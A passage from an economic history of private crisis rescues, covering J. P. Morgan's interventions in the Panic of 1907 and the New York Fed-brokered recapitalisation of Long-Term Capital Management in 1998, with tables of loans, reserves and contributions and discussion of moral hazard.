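J. P. Morgan had refused too. According to Moen and Rodgers, Barney came to see him on Sunday the 20th, but Morgan would not meet him. Morgan sent a small team to examine the trust, led by Benjamin Strong, who later became the first head of the New York Fed. Strong had too little time to determine whether it was solvent. A committee of Knickerbocker's own directors concluded that it was, but they could hardly be impartial.

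The runs spread to other trust companies, especially Trust Company of America and Lincoln Trust. By Wednesday 23 October no other bank or trust would lend to Trust Company of America, and its president, Oakleigh Thorne, asked Morgan for help. Strong's team reviewed the company for four hours. Morgan then arranged cash from clearinghouse banks for both trusts. The *Introduction* to Moen and Rodgers's book *Before the Fed* (2025) puts the sum at $3 million, lent against collateral at the going rate for call loans.

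Neither Knickerbocker nor Trust Company of America belonged to the clearinghouse, and neither had a thorough examination. The clearest difference between the two cases is timing. On Sunday, Morgan could still hope that Knickerbocker's closure wouldn't hurt other institutions, but by Wednesday he had seen the runs spread. The historian Mary O'Sullivan, whose view Moen and Rodgers report, thinks he helped Trust Company of America in order to stop the runs before they reached the banks.

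### The money pools and the suspension

On Thursday 24 October the panic reached the stock exchange. Trust companies needed cash for their depositors and apparently recalled many of their call loans. Brokers found almost no new lenders, and that afternoon the quoted interest rate reached 100% a year. Morgan then announced that a group of banks would lend up to $25 million to brokers on the exchange floor. Share prices were plunging, so the lenders could not rely on the collateral. They auctioned the money instead of fixing a rate, and it went at 60%. The next day a second pool lent $10 million at 35%.

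These rates were very high, but a broker might need the money for only a night. At 60% a year, borrowing $100,000 overnight cost about $164. If he had instead sold $100,000 of shares for 1% less than they would fetch the next day, he would have lost $1,000. The high rates also discouraged borrowers who did not need the money, as Bagehot recommended, but limiting the total lent went against his advice to lend freely.

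The private pools had indirect public support. On the same day, the Treasury deposited $25 million, interest-free, in New York's national banks, and Morgan advised Treasury Secretary George Cortelyou on where to put it. Clearinghouse banks received these deposits and supplied most of the money for Morgan's rescues, so it is impossible to know how much they would have lent without the Treasury.

On Saturday 26 October the clearinghouse authorised loan certificates, and its members restricted cash payments. Morgan had been reluctant to issue certificates earlier because he feared depositors would take them as a sign of weakness. The trust companies did not join the suspension, but they also often paid with certified cheques that were good only through the clearinghouse.

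### A city, the trusts and a brokerage

New York City had failed to sell its debt that summer and was running out of cash. On 28 October, Morgan agreed to arrange $30 million for the city at 6%. He underwrote its notes with clearinghouse certificates backed by two large banks, First National and National City. He could not have done this a few days earlier, because the clearinghouse had not yet authorised any certificates.

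The trust companies took longer to cooperate. Clearinghouse officials had said from the start that the trusts should find their own solution, but Morgan could not persuade the trust presidents to support Trust Company of America while the runs were at their worst. Only in early November, in his library, did they agree to lend jointly to the trusts that were still losing deposits. The loan carried 6% interest and required collateral.

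Accounts differ on the size and date of the loan. Tallman writes that the trusts provided $25 million on 4 November. Moen and Rodgers, using the books in which Morgan's firm recorded such deals, give $6 million on 6 November. In a later article in the magazine *Financial History*, Moen and Rodgers (2026) describe a badly drafted agreement, a mispriced loan, and lenders who took back money they had promised. Those withdrawals could explain how a pledge of $25 million became a loan of $6 million, although neither account makes this connection. The borrowing trusts repaid the loan in 1908.

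The brokerage Moore and Schley had borrowed heavily against industrial shares, which lenders trusted less than railroad securities, and it had run out of better collateral. Its weak holdings included shares in Tennessee Coal and Iron, a steelmaker. Morgan proposed that United States Steel, the giant company he had put together in 1901, buy Tennessee Coal and Iron so that the brokerage could exchange its declining securities for stronger ones. United States Steel's finance committee advised against the purchase, but Morgan overruled it. His own investigators had not had time to examine the brokerage properly.

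The deal also depended on President Theodore Roosevelt not objecting, because it made the country's dominant steelmaker larger and the government might have challenged it as a threat to competition. Roosevelt let it pass. Moen and Rodgers think his tacit approval may have prevented a series of brokerage failures. It also let Morgan's steel company take over another producer when the sellers could not wait for a better price.

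| Date in 1907 | Borrower | Amount | Lenders | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Trust Company of America and Lincoln Trust | $3 million | Clearinghouse banks | Call-loan rate, with collateral |
| 24 October | Stockbrokers | $25 million | Group of banks | Auction, 60% |
| 25 October | Stockbrokers | $10 million | Group of banks | Auction, 35% |
| 28 October | New York City | $30 million | Morgan's group, with First National and National City | 6%, on the city's notes |
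| 4 to 6 November | Weak trust companies | $6 million or $25 million | Other trust companies | 6%, with collateral |
| 4 to 6 November | Moore and Schley | $18 million or $25 million | United States Steel and a group of investors | 6%, negotiated |

(For Moore and Schley, the lower figure comes from Moen and Rodgers's book and the higher one from their 2022 paper.)

### Did the bankers halt the panic?

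Morgan contributed mainly by persuading other people to lend. His firm's books show direct pledges of only $1 million to Trust Company of America and $512,500 to the trust companies' joint loan, although newspapers credited him with putting in $50 million of his own money.

The money pools probably spared the stock exchange a closure like that of 1873. But if the panic had ended there, cash should have started returning to the banks, and it did not. Tallman and Moen (2007), in *Liquidity Creation without a Lender of Last Resort*, trace the cash reserves of the clearinghouse's members from week to week:

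| Week ending | Reserves |
|---|---|
| 19 October | $267 million |
| 26 October | $255 million |
| 2 November | $224 million |
| 23 November | $216 million |

The largest weekly loss came after both money pools and the suspension. Call loans still cost about 50% in the week after Knickerbocker closed, and the premium on cash peaked in mid-November. The trust companies lost $255 million of deposits, or 37%, between August and December. The Yale New Bagehot Project's case study of 1907 concludes that the money from Morgan and the Treasury failed to reassure depositors and investors.

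Morgan's rescues were also small beside the other measures. Moen and Rodgers set his $96 million, which leaves out the first $3 million for the two trusts, against these totals for the whole country, most of which they took from Sprague's history of the crises:

| Source of relief | Amount |
|---|---|
| Clearinghouse certificates for use between large institutions | $208 million |
| Clearinghouse paper for the public | $250 million |
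| Gold | $90 million |
| Government deposits | $73 million |
| New bank notes | $52 million |
| Silver | $5 million |

These amounts can't be added up, because they overlap and had different effects. The city's notes depended on clearinghouse certificates, so part of Morgan's total is already counted in the first line, and an overnight loan to a broker did much less than the same amount of gold that stayed in the country. Morgan's rescues and the certificates moved existing money or substituted for it. Only the last four items, $220 million in all, added to the money supply.

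New York's banks paid out more cash than they took in during the panic. Maurice Muhleman, a writer on banking at the time, calculated that they gained $151 million between 19 October and the end of the year: about $46 million from the Treasury, $85 million from gold imports and $20 million from new notes they issued themselves. Yet their reserves fell by $24 million over the same period. About $175 million, nearly twice the total of Morgan's rescues, must therefore have left, much of it for banks in the interior that were hoarding cash.

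Imported gold refilled the banks' reserves. As in 1893, the premium on cash during the suspension made importing gold profitable. Net imports had reached only $39 million by 23 November, when the banks were $54 million short of their legally required reserves. By 11 January 1908 net imports had passed $100 million and the shortfall was gone. The banks resumed cash payments that month, and the clearinghouse cancelled its last certificates in March.

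Morgan tried to bring the gold sooner by asking the Banque de France, the French central bank, to lend $30 million to a private group, but it refused. In late November the bank did release American gold coins from its vault, but in exchange for ordinary trade bills from cotton sales rather than a consortium's promise to repay.

Moen and Rodgers reply that Morgan's timing may have mattered more than the amount he provided, because early money stops fear from spreading. This is plausible for the stock exchange. Brokers who could not borrow on 24 October would have had to sell their shares, and the banks that had lent against those shares would have lost money too. The argument is harder to accept for the trust companies, because the runs continued for two weeks after he first helped them. The bankers kept the exchange open and allowed time for gold to arrive, largely at the expense of depositors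 who could not get their cash.

### Were the certificates too late?

*O.M.W. Sprague (the Man who "Wrote the Book" on Financial Crises)* (Rockoff, 2013) describes Sprague as the country's leading expert on financial crises at the time. Sprague thought the clearinghouse's most serious error in 1907 was its delay in issuing certificates, which it authorised four days after Knickerbocker closed. He argued that the banks could have avoided the suspension if the clearinghouse had acted at once. Wicker thinks earlier certificates might also have made the stock exchange's improvised money pools unnecessary.

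The reserve figures support Sprague in one respect. When the members restricted cash payments on 26 October, they had lost only $12 million of their $267 million in reserves and still met the legal minimum. They suspended payments before they were short of cash, because of what they expected to happen. Issuing certificates earlier might have made them less fearful.

But New York's banks had issued certificates early in the panic of 1893 and still suspended payments. In 1907 the runs were on trust companies, which could not borrow certificates however early they were issued. Early certificates would have helped a trust only if a member bank had lent it the cash the certificates saved, and the clearinghouse had just refused to lend to Knickerbocker.

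The decision that left the trusts outside the clearinghouse may therefore have done more harm than the four days' delay. In Chicago, trust companies belonged to the clearinghouse, and Tallman cites earlier research finding that they came through the panic relatively steadily. But Chicago had no trust like the Knickerbocker, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

The members also had something to gain from the trusts' troubles, because the banks with the most cash to lend were competing with the firms that most needed it. By late November 1908, deposits at New York's national banks were 47% above their level before the panic, while those at the trust companies were up by less than 5%. The economist Glen Donaldson has examined whether clearinghouse banks exploited their control of cash during the crisis. The shift in deposits does not prove that they did, because frightened depositors would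 have moved to better-protected banks anyway.

### Solvency or past business

Moen and Rodgers offer another explanation of whom Morgan helped. They searched the books that recorded his syndicates, the temporary groups of investors he formed to buy new securities. Six parties asked him for help in the panic: Knickerbocker, the two other trusts, Moore and Schley, the city and the stock exchange. All except the exchange had previously dealt with him through these syndicates, and he refused only Knickerbocker.

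Morgan's experience with Barney was bad. In 1901, Knickerbocker had organised a syndicate for a company meant to combine salmon canneries on the Pacific coast. Barney led the investors to expect that the main rival would join. It did not, and a price war put the company into receivership in 1903. Morgan lost $217,184 of the $500,000 he had committed. He lost another $261,304 on bonds of the New Haven railroad, which faced competition from Morse's steamships. Of Morgan's nearly 200 syndicates between 1901 and 1907, ten lost money, and these two accounted for more than half of the total loss. Thorne, by contrast, had quietly helped the same railroad acquire a vital stretch of line.

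Moen and Rodgers conclude that Morgan relied more on these experiences than on his committees. He went against the Knickerbocker directors, who thought their trust was solvent, and against United States Steel's finance committee. Moen and Rodgers accept that they have too few cases for a statistical test. Because the cases include only one refusal, many other rules would fit them equally well, such as that Morgan refused the first trust company and became more willing once the runs had spread. He had also done business with hundreds of firms, so past dealings with an applicant were to be expected. Strong's team never declared Knickerbocker solvent, so Morgan did not overrule his own examiners by refusing it.

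Morgan did not wait for proof of solvency. Among the firms he helped, only Lincoln Trust had more than a hurried examination. He told a congressional committee in 1912 that a man he did not trust could not get money from him "on all the bonds in Christendom". Bagehot's rule was nearly the opposite, that the lender should judge the security. Judging the borrower's character has an advantage when there is no time to value collateral and the borrower may be lying. But it does little for a sound firm whose managers the lender dislikes or has never met.

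Knickerbocker may have been such a firm. It reopened in March 1908, and Moen and Rodgers infer that it had been solvent. They speculate that if Morgan had helped it, the panic might never have happened. Both claims are uncertain. Markets had calmed by March, so assets that covered the trust's debts then might not have covered them in October. When Morgan did help Trust Company of America, the runs on it and other trusts continued.

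Moen and Rodgers also looked for Morgan's influence in bond prices. If investors thought he would rescue his own clients, the bonds he had underwritten should have fallen less in price than others. They compared 22 railroad bonds, half of them underwritten by Morgan, over 43 weeks. After the last rescue announcement, yields, which rise when bond prices fall, rose by 0.16 percentage points on his riskier bonds and by 0.36 points on comparable bonds from other bankers. There was hardly any difference for safer bonds.

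Over the whole period, Morgan's riskier bonds yielded almost a full percentage point less than the others, so investors already thought them safer, and safer bonds usually fall less in a panic, regardless of who sold them. When Moen and Rodgers allow for this lasting gap, the extra advantage after the announcements is about 0.15 points and is statistically significant only at the weak 10% level. Weekly yields also change slowly, so 43 weeks of data contain less information than 43 independent observations would. At most, the result shows that investors expected Morgan to look after his own clients, not that he calmed the market as a whole.

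*Before the Fed*, by Moen and Rodgers, lists forty actions that Morgan and his predecessors took in crises. Its chapter *Panic of 1907* counts sixteen in that panic alone, five of them international. The book argues that Morgan had to offer lenders a profit because he had no central bank behind him. When collateral was good, his loans carried the going rate; when it was poor, he negotiated a higher one; and when it was collapsing, he turned to auctions. In this view, he wanted both profit and a stable market in which to earn it.

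The accounts of Morgan's firms fit that mixture of motives. The firms lost $21.5 million in 1907 and made $13.3 million in 1908. His recorded pledges to the rescues were only $1.5 million, so they cannot explain most of the loss. Moen and Rodgers (2022) suggest that securities the firms held had fallen in value. If so, Morgan had far more to lose from falling markets than he put into the rescues.

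### Whose needs did the largest banks serve?

Ellis Tallman and Jon Moen have studied a similar question about the banks and reached two different answers. In 2007 they argued that New York's six largest national banks had deliberately acted as a lender of last resort. Between August and December the six lost about $27 million of cash, yet they borrowed $53 million in loan certificates. They also increased their lending by more than $40 million. Tallman and Moen inferred that these banks had borrowed beyond their own needs to supply the whole market. On this account, the certificates were a stopgap until gold arrived. Between December and February, the six banks' gold and silver rose by $48 million, close to the amount they had borrowed.

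The comparison with lost cash does not establish this, because a bank that borrows only to pay its own debts can still take out more in certificates than it loses in cash. Suppose a bank owes the other members $10 million and pays $7 million in certificates and $3 million in cash. Its certificates are more than twice its loss of cash because paying with them reduced the cash it had to hand over.

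By 2013 Moen and Tallman had become more sceptical. In the paper that found little coordination in the earlier panics, they compared each bank's total net gain or loss through the clearinghouse with the certificates it owed on 9 November. The correlation was −0.55 counting from 14 October and −0.7 counting from 21 October, so the banks that had lost the most tended to have borrowed the most. They call the work preliminary, but they think it points to a "mundane explanation", that banks borrowed when they themselves were short of funds.

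The newer evidence is better because it tracks each bank's payments directly, but it does not show why a bank was short. A bank that loses deposits to its neighbours owes them money at the clearinghouse. So does a bank that lends to a desperate broker, because the broker spends the loan and the recipients deposit the cheques at other banks. A bank that rescued the market and a bank that merely suffered from the panic could therefore look the same in the records. Telling them apart would require data on each bank's new lending as well as its losses.

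Self-interest could account for either pattern. Call loans made up nearly a third of the six banks' lending, so these banks would have been among the main losers if brokers had been forced to sell their shares. They also held nearly 80% of the deposits that other banks kept with New York's national banks, so they had the most to fear from withdrawals by interior banks. New York's clearinghouse banks increased their loans in 1907, whereas they had cut them in 1873 and 1893. By 1907 a few banks were large enough to protect themselves by propping up the market.

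### From Morgan to the Federal Reserve

Despite the rescues, industrial production fell by nearly 17% between 1907 and 1908, and total output fell by about 12% from its peak. The panic was not the only cause, since business had begun to contract in the spring. According to Moen and Rodgers's summary, the economists Carola Frydman, Eric Hilt and Lily Zhou found in 2015 that companies linked to the worst-hit trusts afterwards paid more to borrow, earned lower profits and invested less. This is stronger evidence that the runs themselves did damage than the fall in national output is, because a general recession would also have hurt companies without such links.

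Congress responded in 1908 with the Aldrich–Vreeland Act, which allowed banks to issue emergency currency in a crisis, a lawful version of what clearinghouses had been improvising. The currency seems to have worked when war broke out in Europe in 1914, and Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz later suggested that it had prevented another panic.

Tallman therefore sees no compelling proof in 1907 that the country needed a central bank. Wicker thinks the clearinghouse and its largest members already had the power to stop panics but failed to use it. Admitting the trust companies to the clearinghouse might have been enough. These objections are reasonable, but each remedy depends on banks choosing to help in time. In 1907 the clearinghouse turned down Knickerbocker, and the trust presidents took until November to help one another. Moen and Tallman have argued that the panic led a new generation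 of New York bankers to support a central bank, because it showed them that they could not control risks from outside their own association.

In February 1910 the humour magazine *Puck* put Morgan on its cover, with a caption about a central bank: "Why should Uncle Sam establish one, when Uncle Pierpont is already on the job?" Two years later a House committee chaired by Arsène Pujo began to investigate the concentration of control over money and credit. It found that a small group of banks and trust companies, in which Morgan owned shares, held 341 directorships in 112 corporations with resources of $22 billion. These connections had made the rescues possible, because Morgan knew who had money, who was likely to repay, and who was in no position to refuse him. The committee saw the same connections as evidence that a few men had too much power over everyone else's credit.

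Moen and Rodgers conclude instead that strong leadership will probably remain critical under any system. They may be right, but a central bank can replace a governor who chooses badly or dies, and it has a duty to act whether or not the governor likes the applicant. Nobody had appointed Morgan or could have ordered him to see Charles Barney. Morgan was 70 during the panic. He died in March 1913, and Congress passed the Federal Reserve Act that December.

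## The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998

The United States had a central bank in 1998, but private firms again supplied the money for a rescue. On 23 September, fourteen banks and securities firms agreed to put about $3.6 billion into Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund in Greenwich, Connecticut. A hedge fund is a lightly regulated investment partnership for institutions and wealthy people. LTCM had no depositors who could start a run, but the dozens of financial firms it had borrowed from could demand cash or securities every day.

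John Meriwether, a former vice chairman of the investment bank Salomon Brothers, founded Long-Term Capital Management in 1994. His partners included the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the Nobel Prize in 1997, and David Mullins, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management* reports that the fund returned 20% in its first year, more than 40% in each of the next two, and 17% in 1997.

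### A bet on converging prices

The president of the New York Fed, McDonough (1998), described the fund's basic trade to a House committee that October. The trade depended on the spread, which is the amount by which corporate bond yields exceed Treasury yields. If the spread was unusually wide and the fund expected it to return to normal, the fund bought corporate bonds and sold Treasuries short. To sell short, it borrowed Treasuries and sold them, planning to buy them back later. A general rise in interest rates would lower the value of the corporate bonds but also make the Treasuries cheaper to buy back, so the two effects would roughly cancel. The fund gained if the spread narrowed and lost if it widened.

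Spreads usually move very little, so the fund had to borrow heavily to make much money from them. Suppose a hypothetical fund with $4 million of its own borrows to hold $100 million of corporate bonds and sells short $100 million of Treasuries. Both are long-dated bonds that lose about 7% of their value when their yields rise by one percentage point. If the spread narrows by a tenth of a percentage point, this fund makes $700,000, or 17.5% of its capital. If the spread widens by a quarter of a point, it loses $1.75 million, or 44%. An investor who held the same position without borrowing would lose less than 2%.

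The loss also increases the fund's debt relative to its capital. It now has $2.25 million of capital and about $98 million of bonds, or nearly $44 of bonds for each dollar of capital, compared with $25 before. To get back to $25, it would have to sell about $42 million of bonds while their price is falling.

LTCM relied heavily on borrowed money. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by a committee of federal regulators called the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, puts the fund's assets at more than $125 billion at the end of August 1998. That was over 25 times its capital in January and about 54 times the capital it had left by the end of August. The partners had raised the ratio of assets to capital at the end of 1997 by returning $2.7 billion to investors without reducing the fund's positions. The fund also held derivatives,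 contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, on underlying amounts of about $1.4 trillion. Such totals greatly overstate what a firm can lose, but they indicate how many other firms had contracts with LTCM.

Some large securities firms borrowed as heavily as the fund, relative to their capital. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared the fund with four large firms. GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) gives the fund a ratio of assets to capital of 28 to 1, the same as Lehman Brothers and lower than Merrill Lynch (30) or Goldman Sachs (34). But the firms held less volatile assets, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and they had other sources of income and funding.

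GAO mainly blamed the fund's lenders, including the firms that later paid for the rescue, for not enforcing their own standards. They let LTCM trade with no initial margin, the deposit that normally protects a lender against future losses. Regulators spoke of a "halo effect" around the partners. Each lender knew only its own dealings with the fund, so nobody outside LTCM could tell how much it had at stake in total.

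### Six weeks of losses

LTCM traded in many countries and expected gains in some to offset losses in others. On 17 August 1998, Russia devalued the rouble and stopped payments on its debt. Investors around the world sold risky bonds and bought the safest ones, and spreads widened nearly everywhere at once. As the President's Working Group points out, the fund had diversified across markets but not across strategies, because most of its positions were bets that spreads would narrow.

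| Date in 1998 | Fund's capital |
|---|---|
| 1 January | $4.8 billion |
| 31 July | $4.1 billion |
| 31 August | $2.3 billion |
| 28 September, before the new money | about $0.4 billion |

The fund's worst day came early, on a Friday in August. It lost $553 million that day, or 15% of its capital, according to Roger Lowenstein's history of the fund, quoted in Region Focus (2009), the Richmond Fed's magazine. The partners had calculated that they were unlikely to lose more than $35 million in a day.

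The partners could not easily sell the fund's positions. In some futures markets, the fund held more than 5% of all outstanding contracts, and in a few cases well over 10%, so its own selling would have pushed prices against it. On 2 September the partners wrote to their investors that the fund had lost 52% since January and needed new capital. Within days the letter was widely known. Lenders began to value the fund's collateral at the prices they might get in a forced sale, and asked for more. Bear Stearns, the securities firm that settled the fund's trades and kept its records, also demanded collateral. By Monday 21 September, further losses could have caused a default as early as that Wednesday.

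At market prices, the fund was still solvent, with perhaps $400 million more in assets than debts. But if it still held anything like $125 billion of assets, a fall of a third of one percent in their value would have made it insolvent. A loan would have given the fund cash to meet the next demands for collateral, but no more capital to absorb losses. The rescuers therefore had to buy a share of the fund, which was riskier than lending through a clearinghouse because an owner has no collateral and is paid last.

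### Why everyone would have sold at once

When an American company goes bankrupt, a rule called the automatic stay normally stops its creditors from seizing its property while a court decides who gets what. Congress had exempted many financial contracts from this rule. If LTCM defaulted, a firm that had derivatives contracts with it could "close out", which meant ending the contracts at once, netting the two sides' debts, and selling the fund's collateral without asking a judge. Many contracts also had cross-default clauses, under which a default to one firm counts as a default to others, so dozens of firms could have closed out on the same day.

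The exemption is useful because banks often balance a contract with one firm by making the opposite contract with another. If the first firm defaults, the bank is left with an unbalanced bet that may lose money while a court deliberates. The President's Working Group thought lenders' losses would have been worse without the right to close out. But when many firms close out at once, each firm's sales lower the price the others receive.

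Suppose ten banks have each lent a fund $98 million against $100 million of the same bonds. Each bank also owns $200 million of these bonds. The fund defaults, the banks sell the collateral one after another, and each sale lowers the price by half a percentage point. The first bank gets $99.5 million, and the first four all recover their loans. The tenth gets only $95 million. The last six banks lose a total of $10.5 million on their loans, so no bank wants to wait. But the sales have lowered the price by 5%, so the ten banks also lose $100 million in total on the bonds they own.

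All ten would be better off if each put $5 million into the fund, even if they never got it back, as long as the money let the fund sell slowly enough to prevent most of the fall in price. But if nine paid and the plan still worked, the tenth would get the same benefit for free.

McDonough made a similar argument to Congress. LTCM's counterparties, the firms on the other side of its contracts, would have lost very little if they could have closed out at existing prices. But if many of them had rushed to close out hundreds of billions of dollars of transactions, prices would have moved sharply. He was less concerned about these firms than about investors who had never dealt with the fund. He thought some credit markets might stop working for a day or more, making it more expensive for American businesses to borrow.

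The lenders also had a legal reason to keep the fund out of bankruptcy. It was a partnership registered in the Cayman Islands, and if it declared bankruptcy there, they could not be sure of selling their collateral without delay.

LTCM estimated that its 17 largest counterparties would lose between $3 billion and $5 billion if it defaulted. Some of the firms that joined the rescue estimated that they could each lose $300 million to $500 million. LTCM's total may be unreliable, because the fund wanted to frighten its creditors. A bank could check its own exposure, but it could only guess at prices in a market where everyone was selling. The New York Fed later testified that losses of this size would not have threatened any of the firms with failure.

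### What the New York Fed did

The partners had been looking for money since late August. On 17 September Jon Corzine, the co-chairman of Goldman Sachs, agreed to lead a group that would raise at least $2 billion. He then discovered that the investors he meant to approach had already turned the fund down.

On Sunday 20 September, Peter Fisher, who headed the New York Fed's markets group, went to Greenwich with an official from the Treasury. The partners told them how large the positions were and which firms were most exposed. The Fed had no authority over hedge funds, and its officials relied on the partners' account without examining the fund's books.

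Early on Tuesday, Fisher met Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, the firms he thought knew the most about the fund. The Swiss bank UBS joined them later. Two working groups studied whether other firms could take over the fund's bond and share positions directly, and concluded that this was not feasible. A third drew up a plan for the main creditors to buy most of the fund together, which all four firms regarded as a last resort. That evening the four firms presented the plan to a meeting of thirteen firms at the New York Fed. According to Fleming and Liu, the firms disagreed about how much each should pay and would not commit at such short notice.

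The New York Fed chose whom to invite, explained the danger and hosted the meeting. It did not negotiate the terms or approve the agreement, and it gave no guarantee. McDonough told Congress that "not one penny of public money was spent or committed".

He also said that no Fed official had pressured anyone. GAO's *Responses to Questions Concerning Long-Term Capital Management and Related Events* (2000) found no evidence of direct pressure, but said that a call from the New York Fed might have created indirect pressure. The Fed supervised three of the firms that paid. At least ten of the fourteen had applications before the Fed, some of them for mergers, at the time or later. All but one were among the dealers with which the Fed traded government bonds. These firms had good reason to stay on friendly terms with it. But a firm could evidently refuse to pay, since Bear Stearns, which was also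 one of those dealers, did so.

Officials at the New York Fed told GAO that the creditors would probably not have cooperated without them. That seems likely, because the firms were competitors, had about two days, and did not already belong to a common association, as New York's banks had with the clearinghouse.

### Buffett's offer

On Wednesday morning, just before the talks were due to resume, McDonough heard that another group was about to bid for the fund. He suspended the talks until one o'clock. At about 11:30 the partners received an offer of $250 million from Berkshire Hathaway, run by the investor Warren Buffett, together with the insurer American International Group (AIG) and Goldman Sachs. The offer expired at 12:30.

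The bidders were prepared to commit $4 billion: $3 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, $700 million from AIG and $300 million from Goldman Sachs. The total matches Fleming and Liu's description of a $250 million purchase followed by $3.75 billion of new capital. Goldman Sachs was therefore bidding for the fund while also serving as one of the four firms leading the rival plan.

The offer lapsed because the partners did not accept it in time. They said they could not sell the fund without the approval of its more than 100 investors, which they could not get within an hour. GAO adds that Berkshire Hathaway's representatives were unable to change the terms. Region Focus reports another explanation, that Meriwether expected a better deal from the consortium. Lowenstein thinks Meriwether could probably have accepted if he had wanted to, since lawyers often settle such details afterwards.

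The partners had a reason to wait. Buffett offered the existing owners $250 million and would have brought in new managers, while the consortium's plan left the owners a tenth of the fund, worth about $400 million, and kept the partners employed. But waiting was a serious risk, because the consortium had not yet agreed to anything. McDonough had warned an LTCM official that it might never form and that "a bird in the hand is worth two in the bush". He told Congress that this warning was as close as a central banker should ever come to encouraging a particular outcome.

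The partners had both a legal reason and a personal interest in refusing the offer, so we can't tell from their refusal which mattered more. McDonough had stopped the talks to make way for the offer and advised the partners to consider it seriously, so he can hardly be accused of blocking a private sale. But the New York Fed had given the partners an alternative to Buffett by gathering the creditors.

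### Who paid and what they got

The talks resumed shortly after one o'clock, and at about six the firms agreed. They paid on 28 September.

| Firms | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Bankers Trust, Barclays, Chase Manhattan, Credit Suisse First Boston, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley Dean Witter, Salomon Smith Barney, UBS | about $300 million each |
| Société Générale | about $125 million |
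| Lehman Brothers, Paribas | about $100 million each |
| Bear Stearns, Crédit Agricole | nothing |

The firms contributed about $3.625 billion in total. The usual contribution was $300 million, which matched the low end of the losses that some of them feared from a default. A firm that expected to lose that much in a default would have lost no more by contributing, even if its investment became worthless, and it could reasonably hope to get most of the money back.

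This calculation works only if the rescue depended on that firm's money. Bear Stearns and Crédit Agricole benefited from calmer markets without paying. Neither McDonough nor GAO explained why the two firms didn't contribute. Bear Stearns had partly protected itself by demanding collateral and ending the fund's intraday credit, but it still lent the fund securities and would have had to close out its positions along with the other firms.

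In return, the fourteen firms received 90% of the fund and control over it. Each had a seat on the board of a new company that supervised the fund. Six of them sent employees to the fund's offices, where they had authority over its investments, borrowing, hiring and pay. The old partners ran the daily business with limited salaries and no bonuses. Greenspan (1998), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, explained in *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management* that the creditors had left the old owners a tenth so that some of the managers would stay and help sell the positions. The creditors thought the contracts would be far harder to untangle without those managers. Greenspan called this regrettable.

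The agreement was for three years, but the firms needed only fifteen months. In the summer of 1999, the fund returned $1 billion to the firms and about $300 million to the original investors. It returned another $1.6 billion to the firms in September and $925 million in December. The figures for the firms are rounded, and GAO says the December payment returned the last of the $3.6 billion. By early 2000, the partners were closing the fund, and several had already started another.

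The repayment suggests that the fund's positions were worth much more in a slow sale than in a rushed one. As in 1890 and 1907, however, the private rescue was only one of the supports. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates at the end of September 1998 and again in October to steady financial markets, and it is impossible to know whether the creditors would have recovered all their money without those cuts.

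### A private solution or a hidden guarantee?

The Fed's defenders emphasise that the people who had made the mistakes paid for them. The owners lost more than 90% of their money, and the creditors risked their own money to fix a problem they had helped to cause. Fleming and Liu argue that this created less moral hazard than a rescue with public funds would have.

Greenspan based his defence on the danger of a fire sale. He said the fund's troubles might hardly have mattered eighteen months earlier, but markets were now fragile and a forced sale could harm people who had no connection with the fund. He compared the meeting to the one J.P. Morgan held in his library in 1907. Unlike the Fed, Morgan's firm pledged some of its own money. When a member of Congress asked Greenspan for the probability of a wider collapse, he guessed that it was "significantly below 50 percent" but large enough to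 worry about.

This can be a good reason to act. If a collapse has a 10% chance of costing the economy $100 billion, preventing it is worth $10 billion, far more than a meeting costs. But the same reasoning would justify stepping in repeatedly, and the case for acting must then account for the risks that firms take because they expect help. Greenspan partly conceded this, accepting that official involvement raises the question of moral hazard whenever it softens private losses, "even as obliquely as in this episode". He replied that people who have just lived through a fire sale become more cautious out of fear, and that fear is a poor guide to how much risk to take.

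Critics asked why the Fed should concern itself with a partnership that had a few dozen employees and a small group of wealthy investors. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (1999) describes their worry that other funds would take larger risks if they thought they were too big to fail. It also describes a deeper disagreement among economists. Some think financial crises mostly reflect problems in the wider economy and that regulators exaggerate the danger of one failure causing others. Others think markets are prone to panic, so someone must be ready to contain it.

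Some critics also pointed to Buffett's offer as proof that a private buyer existed. But the offer had lapsed by the time the firms resumed talks, and nobody knew of another buyer. If the talks had ended then, the fund might have defaulted that week. The critics have a stronger argument if they mean that the New York Fed should never have called the creditors together. With no hope of a consortium, the partners might have tried harder to accept Buffett's terms, although he might also have had less reason to offer $250 million.

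According to Region Focus, other critics thought the Fed should have let the fund fail and stood ready to lend to any bank that was short of cash. This would have been closer to Bagehot's advice. But four of the consortium's members were investment banks, which the Fed's ordinary lending did not cover. Their position would have been rather like that of the trust companies in 1907, which had no access to the clearinghouse's loan certificates. Loans to banks would have reduced the need for fire sales but would not have stopped LTCM's counterparties from closing out their trades.

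The critics' best evidence is a study of bank shares by the economists Bong-Chan Kho, Dong Lee and René Stulz. Around early September, when news of the fund's August losses came out, shares in banks that later joined the rescue fell, while shares in banks with no exposure did not. The economists concluded that investors could tell the two groups apart three weeks before the rescue, so a default need not have caused a general flight from banks. This weakens the argument that confusion would have spread the panic, but it is less relevant to the danger of a fire sale, which can harm a firm even when everyone knows what it owns.

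The moral hazard was probably greater for the lenders than for the owners. Losing nine-tenths of their money and then working under their creditors' supervision would not encourage hedge fund managers to take the same risks. The lenders had let LTCM borrow with no initial margin, and they got back what they put into the rescue. Next time, a careless lender might expect the Fed to summon the others to share the cost. But the lenders had $3.6 billion at risk for more than a year, with no promise of public help. GAO said the long-term effect was unknown, but thought such interventions could weaken market discipline over time.

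### How banks priced one another

In *The Costs and Benefits of Moral Suasion* (2002), Craig Furfine, an economist at the Chicago Fed, looked for signs of the rescue's benefits and costs in the interest rates banks charged one another for overnight loans. Because these loans were unsecured, lenders would lose money if the borrower failed before morning.

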